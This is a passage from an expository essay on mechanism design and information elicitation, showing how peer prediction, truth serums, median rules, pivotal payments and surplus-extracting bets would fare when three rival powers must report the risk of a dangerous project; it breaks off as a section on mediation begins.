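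Experimental evidence suggests that people do not settle on honesty just because it is an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a private signal to report. Workers paid a flat fee told the truth more often than those given peer-prediction payments. Kong and colleagues caution that reporting the signal took almost no effort, so incentives had little to improve, and that the workers saw only the payoffs and were not told that honesty was an equilibrium. Governments would have advisers to explain this, but those advisers would also notice the equilibrium with higher payoffs than honesty.

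A power may also misreport if it cares about something other than its average payment. Suppose a government wants only to announce a squared error below 0.1. After a "high" result, an honest report always misses that target, with an error of 0.177 or 0.335 depending on what the other power says. Saying "low" gives an error of 0.067 whenever the other power says "low", which happens 42% of the time. Miller and colleagues propose paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, because a participant who wants the prize then wants the highest average score. This works only if the participant gains nothing else from its score.

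Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, set a stricter standard. Honesty must give a participant at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. They found that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, so they designed one called *enforced agreement*, which meets it for questions with two possible signals.

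Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, meets the standard for rankings. Participants rank a set of options, and each receives a payment for every pair that a randomly drawn peer ranks in the same order. The proof covers a class of models that includes the standard ones, in which each person's ranking is a noisy version of a common order. Powers could use such a method to rank designs for a project from safest to most dangerous, but the ranking would not show whether even the safest design had a risk below 5%.

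### Powers that start from different assumptions

In the worked case, the payer and the powers share the prior of 0.3. Suppose C starts from 0.7 while the payer still uses 0.3. C has no stake in this example and is only trying to give an accurate forecast. If C's study comes out "low", C thinks there is a 0.421 chance that another power's came out "high". The payer will enter C's forecast as 0.579 if C says "high" and as 0.258 if C says "low". Since 0.579 is slightly closer to 0.421, C says "high" even though its study came out "low".

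Miller and colleagues would also let participants report their priors, preferably before they see the evidence, so that the payer can use each participant's own numbers in the calculation. Where many past ratings exist, the payer can use them to estimate the prior and the reliability of the signals. Neither remedy fits the three powers well, because their scientists have already seen the evidence and an untried project has no past ratings. If A says 4% and C says 8%, the payer cannot tell whether they found different evidence or began with different assumptions.

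Rival powers spy on each other, which causes a further problem. If A learns that B is about to say "low", A does best to say "low" too, whatever its own study found. Miller and colleagues compare the problem to that of the yes-man, an employee who has his own view of a plan but also a hint of what his boss thinks. No score based on the boss's opinion can elicit the employee's view alone, because the hint helps him predict the boss.

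### Asking what the others will say

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in *Science* in 2004, works without the payer knowing the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of all respondents will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer i receives

ln(sᵢ/gᵢ) + w Σⱼ sⱼ ln(qⱼ/sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, qⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, gᵢ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer i, and w is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term scores the respondent's prediction by the logarithmic rule.

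An honest answer tends to be surprisingly common because people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. In the worked case, respondents who saw "high" predict that 58% will say "high", and those who saw "low" predict 26%. The average prediction lies between the two, so someone who saw "high" expects the share saying "high" to exceed it. If the project is dangerous, 80% of a large, honest crowd will say "high" and the geometric mean of the predictions will be 49%, so "high" scores ln(0.80/0.49), or about 0.49, and "low" scores −0.86. If the project is safe, "high" scores −0.42 and "low" scores 0.19. A respondent who saw "high" puts the chance of danger at 0.632, and so expects to score 0.15 by saying "high" and −0.47 by saying "low".

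The respondents must still share a prior, though the payer need not know it, and there must be a great many of them. With only three powers, each answer is a third of the total, so a power could make an answer surprisingly common just by giving it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, add that Prelec proved only that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium, so other equilibria may pay just as much. They credit later variants, including the *robust Bayesian truth serum*, with making the idea work for small groups, but these variants do not solve the problem of competing equilibria.

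Kong and Schoenebeck also found that, for a large class of methods, if the payer does not know the prior, honesty cannot be guaranteed to pay more than an agreement to swap the labels "high" and "low". They consider such swaps unnatural and risky, because everyone has to coordinate perfectly. Apart from these swaps, their own *disagreement mechanism* makes honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium in which all participants use the same strategy. It rewards each participant for agreeing with similar reports but lowers the total when everyone agrees, so those who collude reduce their joint earnings. They state the result for more than three participants, so it does not cover A, B and C alone. The mechanism too requires a shared prior.

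### Learning from many questions

If the same participants answer many similar questions, the payer can estimate how often their answers would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding two participants for agreeing on the same question and subtracting how often their answers to different questions agree. In the worked case, two honest powers agree 68% of the time on the same question and 53% of the time on different questions, so each scores about 0.15. Two powers that always say "low" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so each scores zero.

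Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, extends this idea. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018), the measure compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two participants answered independently. One version adds up the absolute differences:

Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|,

where x and y are the two participants' answers. Two honest powers in the worked case score 0.302. If A relabels a random half of its "high" results as "low", the score falls to 0.151, and if A always says "low", it falls to zero. No way of altering or blurring one's own answers without further information can raise it, by a theorem that information theorists call the data processing inequality. Swapping the labels leaves the score unchanged, as Kong and Schoenebeck's earlier result would lead one to expect.

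To calculate the score, however, the payer needs to know how often each pair of answers occurs, and one question yields one pair.

| Method | What it needs | Whether A, B and C can supply it on one unique question |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | A prior and signal reliabilities that the payer also knows | Only if they agree on both in advance |
| Bayesian truth serum | A shared prior and very many respondents | No, they are too few |
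| Small-group variants | A shared prior | Doubtful, since they may start from different assumptions |
| Many-question methods | Many similar questions | No, unless they split the project into many similar parts |

Splitting the project into many smaller questions might help somewhat. For example, powers considering the release of an altered organism could each assess hundreds of its possible interactions with other species, and the payer could score those assessments. But a power that knew which few interactions would determine the decision could lie about those and answer honestly about the rest.

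All of these methods also tend to discourage the participant who knows something the others have missed. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert who expects to be paid for agreement may say Florida too. They cite work by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who found that participants can coordinate on whatever takes the least effort to observe. For example, students who grade each other's essays may agree more reliably on the grammar than on the argument. If A alone has discovered a serious flaw in the project, that is the most valuable information anyone has, but honest reports from B and C will make A's warning look like an error.

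Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking the best-informed participants both for their own view and for what less-informed participants would say, and paying more for knowledge that is harder to obtain. This assumes that experts can predict what non-experts believe. For a single question, it also assumes that the payer knows how to rank the kinds of information. Rival powers would probably not agree on a ranking, because each would want its own laboratories at the top.

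### Blocs and last words

With three participants, peer prediction can run without outside money. Miller and colleagues describe a scheme that would score A against B, B against C, and C against A. A would then pay B's score, B would pay C's, and C would pay A's, so no power could influence the score it pays. The three can no longer profit together by always saying "low", because the money only circulates among them. But they also do no worse than honest powers, since both average zero, so a power that wants the project approved loses nothing by proposing that all three say "low".

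Miller and colleagues leave open whether some participants could collude at the expense of the rest. In the worked case, B and C can. Both would lose from the project, so suppose they agree always to say "high" while A reports honestly. B's average squared error is the lowest, at 0.177, because C always agrees with it. C's is 0.275 and A's is 0.409. After the payments go round, A has lost 0.231k, which B and C have gained between them. If k is $1bn, they stop the project and collect $231m from A, even though A told the truth. Apart from its stake in the project, A would do best to say "high" as well. Nobody would then pay anything, but nobody would learn anything from the reports either.

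To make collusion harder, Miller and colleagues suggest drawing the pairings at random after the reports are in. That helps in a large group, but if there are only three powers and two are allies, any circle of pairings scores one ally against the other. Miller and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and bringing in an outside expert to check, much as a university provost might review a department that recommends everyone for promotion. But three reports on one question are too few to show a pattern, and rival powers may not accept any expert as an outsider.

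Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings studied collusion in more detail, and Kong and colleagues summarize their results. If participants can agree on a strategy only before they see their signals, a computer search can usually find payments under which honesty is the only equilibrium where everyone follows the same fixed strategy. These payments no longer follow a simple formula, and Jurca and Faltings left open what happens if participants randomize. If participants can coordinate after seeing their signals, there are always several equilibria, even when they cannot pay one another. Jurca and Faltings also examined colluders who can make side payments. Allied states share intelligence after gathering it and can compensate each other with trade or aid, so assuming that they coordinate only beforehand and make no side payments seems to understate their ability to collude.

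When the powers report in turn, the last one has no reason to be honest because no later report will be used to score it. The power before it then has no honest report to predict, and the problem can spread back to the first power. Miller and colleagues prevent this by having the last few participants report simultaneously and scoring them against each other. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes another solution, in which the market may end at random after any report and pays earlier forecasters according to how well they predicted the final one. It also warns that the guarantees of peer prediction do not carry over straightforwardly when the same people trade and check one another's evidence. A, B and C would have to do both. If A happened to report last and claimed a risk of 0%, B and C would lose money for having given higher, accurate estimates.

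### Predicting a panel's median

*Reciprocal scoring* requires less mathematics than these methods, because the payer needs no prior and no estimate of anyone's reliability. In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good track records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median, measured by squared distance. Because the score doesn't depend on the outcome, the method can cover questions that nobody can ever settle, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. The organizers of a later forecasting tournament used it for questions about human extinction.

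Payment alone does not guarantee serious forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They might all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium. But if one of them always models carefully, and the others know this and expect careful modeling to lead them to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium. The method therefore depends on at least one forecaster who would be honest without being paid.

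Their formal model includes the same ingredient. A forecaster who makes effort e receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the true answer θ, chooses a forecast f, and ends up with

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of all the forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects θ and f̄ to be, with weights α/(α + π) and π/(α + π). The model assumes that forecasters have no view of θ before they see their signals. Each then expects both numbers to equal the signal and reports it.

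The result is less reassuring if forecasters begin with a public estimate. Suppose that estimate deserves as much weight as a forecaster's own signal, and α and π are equal. An honest forecast would give the signal a weight of one half, but in equilibrium forecasters give it one third, because they know that everyone has seen the public estimate. If they care only about the prize, so that α is zero, they give their signals no weight. Karger and colleagues cite a similar finding by Waggoner and Chen, who showed in 2014 that paying two people for the closeness of their answers elicits what is common knowledge between them, which rival powers don't need to ask about.

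Suppose each forecaster in the same model also has a stake in a low forecast, gaining s for every unit by which they lower it. If s is the same for everyone and they start with no shared estimate, every forecast falls by s/(2α), regardless of the size of the prize. When s differs between forecasters, a larger prize pulls their forecasts closer together, but the average forecast still falls by the average s divided by 2α. The prize discourages forecasters from differing from one another but doesn't correct a bias they share.

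Karger and colleagues admit four weaknesses in the method. First, forecasters who think the other team is biased may copy the bias, so Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people known for accuracy. Second, forecasters may leave out information that they think the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem: if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Third, some forecasters may be lazy, so organizers can require them to explain their reasoning and reward good explanations. Fourth, friends on opposite teams may coordinate their answers, but anonymity, monitoring and additional teams make this harder.

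These safeguards suit a tournament better than a negotiation. Everyone expects A, B and C to be biased, and each holds classified findings that 50 foreign analysts could not find. Three states can't be anonymous to one another. The powers could instead ask two teams of independent forecasters, but those forecasters would know only what the powers chose to tell them.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in an online experiment, Study 1, using questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for June 30th, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing attention checks. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In another, the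 prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments. The control group's prizes were awarded by lottery.

The main measure was each participant's squared error, standardized against the control group, with lower numbers meaning greater accuracy. The median was −0.52 under reciprocal scoring, −0.53 under Brier scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The two scoring methods were statistically indistinguishable, and both did clearly better than the control group. On a secondary measure, which also counted forecasts of how uncertain each quantity was, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the control group (−0.32). The groups with accuracy prizes spent similar amounts of time on the survey. On most of the ten individual questions,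 the advantage of reciprocal scoring over the control group was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people with no stake in the outcome try about as hard to predict a respected panel as to predict the facts. None of the participants stood to gain from a high oil price or a cold day in Sydney, so it doesn't show what a forecaster with a stake would do. The 17 superforecasters who took part were also competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. If they made up the panel, as seems likely, those prizes gave the panel a reason to be accurate that it wouldn't have on a question nobody can settle.

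In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable estimates, but the forecasters were also being paid for agreeing with the other team. Seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. In early August, the forecasters' median estimate was that about 280,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. The reported number was just under 379,000.

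## Decision rules that take away the gain from lying

Scoring rules try to reward honest reports by more than a party could gain from lying. Mechanism designers instead change the decision rule so that a false report either doesn't affect the decision or leaves the liar worse off. Some of their rules need no payments.

### The median in place of the mean

Suppose A, B and C compare the median of their reports, rather than the mean, with the 5% limit. Honest reports of 4%, 6% and 8% have a median of 6%, so the project stops. A can no longer reverse this by reporting 0.9%, or even 0%, because the median would still be 6%. A could move the median only by reporting more than 6%, which would raise it.

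The same reasoning applies to any median. A participant who wants a result below the median can change it only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from what they want. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with discovering this in 1948, in his work on voting.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the whole family of rules that share this protection. His theorem applies when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each participant has one best result and likes results less, or at least no more, as they move away from it in either direction. Each participant reports only its best result, called its peak. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, state the theorem for results between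 0 and 1. If a rule treats all n participants alike, nobody can ever gain by reporting a false peak exactly when the rule has the form

median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ),

where the r's are the reports and the α's are n + 1 numbers fixed in advance, known as *phantom voters*. If the rule must also follow the group whenever everyone agrees, the lowest phantom has to be 0 and the highest 1.

Three powers would then have two phantoms left to place. With one at 0% and the other at 100%, the rule picks the median report. With both at 100%, it picks the highest report, so any power can veto the project. With both at 0%, it picks the lowest, so any power can launch. With both at 5%, the project proceeds only if all three powers report less than 5%. The mean is not in this family of rules.

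However, Moulin's theorem guarantees only that participants truthfully report the result they *want*, which may not be the probability they believe. A wants the group's estimate to be below 5% whatever the evidence, and B and C want it to be 5% or more. Suppose the three believe the risk is 2%, 4% and 6%. The honest median is 4%, so the project should proceed, but B can stop it and save $50bn by reporting 5%. If every power exaggerates as far as it can, A reports 0%, B and C report 100%, and the median is 100% whatever they believe. The median rule replaces a single power's veto with a majority vote, but the reports still reveal nothing about the risk.

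A median would reveal the powers' beliefs only if each power wanted the group's estimate to be close to its own. Laraki and Varloot assume roughly this about experts. They consider cases where nobody can pay for accuracy because the event is far off or potentially catastrophic, such as a volcanic eruption or irreversible global warming. For an eruption, each expert reports the chance that it will stay below each possible size, and the authorities take the median separately for each size. No expert can then bring the group's probability for any size closer to what they believe by misreporting, even if nobody knows in advance which size would trigger an evacuation.

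Laraki and Varloot are motivated partly by conflicts of interest on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. Their assumption seems least safe there. Like A, an adviser with a financial interest in a drug would want a low estimate of its dangers whatever she believed.

Medians suit choices of quantity better. Suppose the powers have agreed to cool the planet and must decide by how much. A wants 1°C, B wants 0.3°C and C wants none, and each is less satisfied the further the result is from its ideal. The median is 0.3°C. If A demands 3°C, the median stays the same, whereas the mean would rise from 0.43°C to 1.1°C. But when the powers choose a site for a dangerous trial, each wants it as far away as possible. Economists call such preferences *single-dipped*, and Moulin's guarantee against gains from lying does not cover them.

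### Why voting alone does not go further

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a voting rule has at least three possible results, lets participants rank them in any order, and leaves nothing to chance, then someone can sometimes gain by lying. The only exception is a dictatorship, in which one participant's ranking always decides.

For example, three powers, A, B and C, might have to choose among a full launch, a small trial and stopping. A ranks them in that order. B prefers the trial, then stopping, then the launch. C prefers stopping, then the trial, then the launch. If each votes for its favorite and a tie means stopping, the project stops. A can do better by claiming that the trial is its favorite, because the trial then wins by two votes to one. The powers could change the voting rule to prevent this lie, but unless the new rule lets one power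 decide, some power will be able to gain by lying under some other set of rankings.

In this case, the powers can remove the gain from lying by choosing the median of their favorite options, which is the trial. This works if their rankings are single-peaked, meaning that when the three options are ordered from most to least ambitious, each power likes an option less the further it is from its favorite on either side. But a power might reasonably rank the trial last, because it carries most of the danger and brings little of the benefit. That ranking isn't single-peaked, and if the powers may hold it, the median no longer guarantees that nobody can gain by lying.

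If the only options are to launch or to stop, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie about which they prefer. But it doesn't account for how much each power has at stake, so B and C outvote A even though A would gain $30bn more than they would lose.

### Charging a power for changing the decision

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to take into account how much each power stands to gain or lose. The powers add up what each says the project is worth to it, and proceed if the total is positive. A power is *pivotal* if its report changes the decision. It must then pay the net loss that the change causes the others, according to their own reports.

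| Values reported by A, B and C ($bn) | Total | Decision | Payments ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +200, −50, −120 (honest) | +30 | Proceed | A pays 170 |
| +200, −50, −160 | −10 | Stop | B pays 40, C pays 150 |
| +200, −210, −210 | −220 | Stop | Nobody pays |

When all three report honestly, B and C's values add up to −$170bn. Without A the project would stop, so A pays $170bn and has a net gain of $30bn. Neither B nor C changes the decision, so neither pays.

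The price of $170bn depends only on what B and C report, so A can't change it. A can only accept or decline the project at that price, and it makes the right choice by reporting honestly. If the project were worth only $150bn to A, claiming $200bn would get it approved and leave A $20bn worse off. Honesty is therefore best for A whatever the others report, which meets Hurwicz's strict standard. The pivotal rule charges A for the other powers' losses, which they report themselves, whereas the compensation rule charged A its own gain, which the payer had to know beforehand.

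The second row of the table shows what happens if C alone exaggerates. C stops the project by claiming a loss of $160bn, but then pays $150bn to avoid a loss of $120bn. C's lie also makes B pivotal, so B pays $40bn to avoid a loss of $50bn.

If B and C lie together, as in the third row, the protection disappears. Each claims a loss of $210bn, which is enough on its own to outweigh A's gain. Neither is pivotal, so they stop the project, avoid $170bn in losses and pay nothing. To override them, A would have to claim more than $420bn and pay $420bn for a project worth $200bn.

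B and C would not need a treaty to enforce this pact. If one of them went back to an honest report, the project would still stop and that power would still pay nothing, so neither would gain by defecting. They would not need to know A's stake either, since each could claim a loss of a trillion dollars. A single power might do the same by bringing in a client state as a separate participant. The pivotal rule would therefore work only if the rival powers had no allies among themselves, or none willing to coordinate.

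### Keeping the money in the group

A's $170bn has to go to someone whose reports play no part in the decision, or the powers have to destroy it. If it went to B and C, who bear the losses, they would have a reason to raise A's payment. Suppose they split the money equally and B claimed a loss of $79bn. The total would still be positive, at $1bn, so the project would proceed, but A's payment would rise to $199bn and B's share from $85bn to $99.5bn.

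Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how to keep the payments within the group. Their *expected-externality mechanism* charges each power the average loss its report would cause the others, calculated over the values they might have. The charge depends only on that power's own report, so the others can receive the money without being able to influence the amount.

Suppose everyone knows that the project is worth +$200bn or +$100bn to A, −$50bn or −$10bn to B, and −$120bn or −$20bn to C, with each value equally likely and independent of the others. If A reports $200bn, the project always proceeds and costs B and C a combined $100bn on average. If A reports $100bn, it proceeds only when C's loss is $20bn, which lowers their average combined cost to $25bn. A pays the amount that matches its report. By the same reasoning, C pays $35bn for claiming the larger loss and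 nothing for claiming the smaller one. B pays nothing because its value never changes the decision. The other two powers split each payment equally.

With the values in the main example, A pays $100bn and C pays $35bn. After this money is redistributed, A has a net loss of $82.5bn, B gains $67.5bn and C gains $15bn, so all the money stays in the group. C still ends up $105bn worse off than if the project had stopped, so it might refuse to join.

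Honesty is now best only for a power that expects the others to be honest and knows nothing about their particular values. If A's spies learn that C's loss is just $20bn, A knows the project will proceed whichever value it reports, so it reports $100bn and saves $75bn. The designer must also know what each power believes about the others. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* points out that an auctioneer may have good data on what bidders are willing to pay, perhaps from earlier auctions, but arguably never observes what they believe about one another.

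### When one power's evidence changes another's interest

The discussion so far has assumed that each power knows what the project is worth to it, and that the others' information cannot change that. But if B finds evidence that the project is more dangerous than A thought, the project becomes worth less to A as well. Economists call this *interdependent values*.

Pivotal payments can fail badly here. Suppose only B has studied the danger, and B's evidence affects everyone's values as follows.

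| B's evidence | Value to A ($bn) | Value to B ($bn) | Value to C ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | +200 | −50 | −120 | +30 |
| High danger | +100 | −60 | −150 | −110 |

B finds that the danger is low but reports that it is high. The payer uses this report to work out everyone's values and concludes that A and C together would lose $50bn from the project. That loss would have been enough to stop the project without B's, so B is not pivotal and pays nothing. B's lie has cost A and C $80bn and has also removed the payment B would otherwise have owed.

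A different payment fixes this example, with B paying $55bn whenever it reports high danger. If B has found low danger, it would rather lose $50bn than pay $55bn to avoid that loss. If it has found high danger, it will pay $55bn to avoid losing $60bn. This works because the evidence that turns the group against the project also makes B more opposed to it. If high danger mainly hurt B's rivals, so that B lost $60bn when the danger was low and only $40bn when it was high, no charge would work, because it would have to be at least $60bn to deter B from raising a false alarm but at most $40bn for B to be willing to report real danger.

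Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that suitable payments can make honesty the best choice for each participant and still produce the best decision for the group. This works if a single number can express everything a participant privately knows, and that number affects the participant's own ranking of the options in the same direction as the group's total. They also prove that this generally becomes impossible when someone's private information takes more than one number to express.

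A power's private information about a dangerous project almost certainly has two parts. The power knows how much it would gain if all went well, and it has evidence about the danger. Sushil Bikhchandani explains that one number cannot represent both, because other participants care only about the power's evidence on the value they all share, while the power cares about that evidence combined with its private gain.

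Suppose A's evidence of danger is either mild or severe. If it is mild, A expects $50bn of damage to itself, and B and C would lose $170bn between them. If it is severe, A expects $150bn of damage, and B and C would lose $270bn. A values the project at $200bn if it has mild evidence and would gain $250bn before damage, or if it has severe evidence and would gain $350bn. The group should go ahead in the first case, where the total is +$30bn, and stop in the second, where it is −$70bn. But A values any combination of decision and payment the same in both cases. If its payment for a launch depended on what it said about the danger, A would say whatever made the payment smallest.

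If A values the project at exactly $200bn, setting the price at $200bn would leave it indifferent, and it might then tell the truth. The price doesn't help at any other value. If A valued the project at $210bn, it would pay for a launch even with severe evidence, when B and C would lose $270bn. If A valued it at $190bn, it would never pay, even with mild evidence, when a launch would gain the group $20bn.

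The powers could settle for the best rule that ignores what A says about the danger. If mild and severe evidence are equally likely whatever A's own value, B and C lose $220bn on average from a launch, so the rule charges A that amount to launch. It stops some worthwhile projects when A's value is between $170bn and $220bn, and allows some harmful ones when that value is between $220bn and $270bn. In the 1999 working version of their paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu note that such simplifications are possible when there are only two options. With more options, the best workable rule is much harder to find.

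Their main theorem covers a less obvious case, in which a participant has one piece of evidence about each option and each piece affects everyone. Suppose A has studied two designs for the project. One point of good news about the first design is worth $1bn to A and $3bn to the group. One point about the second is worth $1bn to A and $2bn to the group. If both studies come out a point better, the group's comparison of the designs should shift towards the first, but A's does not change, so no payment can get A to reveal the shift. Payments can work only if the value of news about one design relative to the other is the same for A as for the group. Here the ratio is 1:1 for A and 3:2 for the group. Exact matches are so rare that mathematicians give them probability zero.

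Jehiel and Moldovanu place no limit on outside money, so a richer payer would not change the result. In the private-gain example, the result holds even if each power's evidence affects the others only slightly. But it only rules out making the best decision every time, and the loss is presumably small when the dependence is slight. The theorem also assumes that each participant's information is statistically independent of the others', which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most seriously restrictive assumption.

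*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) examines which rules make honesty best whatever the other participants turn out to know, without requiring that the rules produce the best decision. Rival powers would want this protection because it would make spying useless. The paper shows that if the decision involves no randomness and participants have several pieces of private information, only constant rules meet this condition in all but exceptional cases. The powers could agree always to launch or never to launch, but they could not make the decision depend on their evidence.

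*Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), by the same four economists, requires honesty to be best only given what the procedure reveals, and shows by example that rules which respond to evidence can meet this weaker standard. To use such a rule, the powers would have to control exactly what each of them learned about the others' reports, which would be difficult because intelligence services exist to get around such controls.

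Honest reporting can conflict with choosing the best collective project even when each participant's evidence is a single number. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studies a group choosing among m projects. When every participant's evidence is aligned with the group's interest in a suitably strong sense, honest reporting and the best choice are compatible. Without that alignment, in some cases no honest procedure of the kind the paper studies can guarantee more than 1/m of the best possible total, which is what picking a project at random would guarantee. This holds even under a condition that makes better guarantees possible in auctions, namely that good news from one participant adds less to its own valuation when the others' news is already good.

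An auctioneer can choose some bidders at random, bar them from winning, and use what they know, since they no longer have anything to gain by lying. Cohen and colleagues show that the same approach guarantees a quarter of the best possible total value for projects that can turn people away, such as libraries and swimming pools. The powers cannot exclude anyone from a planetary catastrophe, so they cannot use this approach to remove the incentive to lie.

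### Settling the payments after the results

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that the earlier impossibility results implicitly assume that participants can't observe how a decision has turned out for them before payments are final. If they can, an efficient two-stage procedure exists. The powers first report their evidence and carry out the best decision. After seeing its own gain or loss, each power reports that too, and then receives the total of the gains and losses that the *others* report.

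In the example where only B has studied the danger, B can no longer cancel its bill. If the danger is low and B says so, the project goes ahead, A gains $200bn and C loses $120bn. B receives the $80bn difference, which more than covers its own loss of $50bn. If B falsely reports high danger, the project stops and B gets nothing. The payments give B the same stake as the group, so B wants the decision that is actually best for the group.

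To use this procedure, the powers would have to wait until the project's effects were clear and then trust one another's accounts of them. A's payment does not depend on what A says about its own results, so A has no financial reason either to lie about them or to tell the truth. If A wanted to weaken B, it could report a gain of $120bn instead of $200bn and wipe out B's $80bn at no cost to itself.

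The payments are also difficult to finance. After a successful launch, A would pay $170bn, B would receive $80bn and C $150bn, so an outsider would have to add $60bn. After a catastrophe, each power would bear its own losses and owe the total of the others', if it survived to pay. The outsider could recover some of the money through fixed charges, but then some powers might stay out. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which a procedure of this type gets honest reports and the best decision but can never guarantee that both sides are willing to take part.

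### Making each power bet on the others' findings

The three powers' findings are likely to be correlated, as peer prediction requires. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that under the right conditions, an auctioneer can use such a correlation to earn as much on average as if she could see everything the bidders know. She attaches a lottery to each possible report, with a prize that depends on what the other bidders report.

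The worked case from peer prediction, with its prior of 0.3, shows how such a lottery could deter A. In that case, A put the chance of a "high" from B at 25.8% after seeing "low" and at 57.9% after seeing "high". Suppose A could get the $200bn project approved by saying "low". The payer attaches a bet to that answer, so that A receives $161bn if B also says "low" and pays $462bn if B says "high". If A really saw "low", it expects to break even. If A saw "high", it expects to lose $200bn on the bet, which cancels its gain from lying, and a slightly larger bet makes honesty strictly better.

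Unlike a peer-prediction score, this bet matches A's stake and costs the payer nothing on average if A is honest. The payer has to know both probabilities precisely. B's possible reports also have to be varied enough to distinguish everything A might have seen. For example, suppose A could also see a third result, "medium", that left A's beliefs about B's answer midway between those after "high" and "low". Then no bet on B's two answers could break even on average after "medium" and lose money on average after both "high" and "low".

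The bets grow as the connection weakens. At a prior of 1%, deterring the same lie would require A to receive $1.8tn if B said "low" and pay $7.3tn if B said "high". Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that connected evidence would allow some escape from their theorem, but they object that such mechanisms are not very intuitive and may require unlimited payments. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the auctioneer can no longer capture everything if bidders dislike risk or can't pay more than some limit. Both conditions probably hold for governments.

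Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, identify another hidden requirement, which is that the auctioneer can capture the full surplus only if a bidder's beliefs about the others reveal the bidder's own preferences. Suppose two versions of A have run the same study and got the same result, but one would gain twice as much from the project. They hold identical beliefs about what B will say, so the designer cannot use a bet on B's report to distinguish them. Heifetz and Neeman argue that this is the normal case, because if a designer gives any weight to a model in which beliefs do not reveal preferences, they do not reveal them in the combined model either.

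The bets could still help the three powers, who want a sound decision rather than the most revenue. In principle, large enough bets could get each power to reveal its evidence about the danger, and pivotal payments based on that evidence could then get it to reveal its private gain. But the powers would have to accept bets larger than their stakes in the decision and a decision rule that two allies can defeat.

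The bets would also make each power's wealth depend on what a rival reports. In the case with a prior of 0.3, B's choice between "low" and "high" changes A's wealth by $623bn. If B wants to harm A, it has a strong reason to say "high", which only a larger bet on B's own report could offset. If B is willing to sell its report, A can pay it $60bn to say "low" whatever its study found. That payment more than covers B's $50bn loss from the project, and A still gets the project and keeps $101bn of its winnings.

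## Agreements among powers that no one can compel

Nobody could force A to pay the $170bn it owes under the pivotal rule, or keep it from launching if the group voted to stop. The powers have no authority above them, so participation must be voluntary throughout. At every step, each power must prefer the outcome to walking away, given everything it has learned by then, including from the procedure itself.

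Most research on this problem is about war, where walking away from negotiations means fighting. For a dangerous project, walking away might mean that A launches alone while B and C try to prevent it by sanctions, sabotage or force. Each power will reject an agreement that gives it less than it expects from such a struggle, so each has a reason to exaggerate its chances.

### A mediator who can only recommend

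*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two powers that dispute a resource. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. War destroys part of the resource, and the stronger side takes more of what is left. The numbers below come from an experiment on the model in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), scaled to a resource worth $100bn. War destroys $30bn of it, and each power has a 50% chance of being strong.

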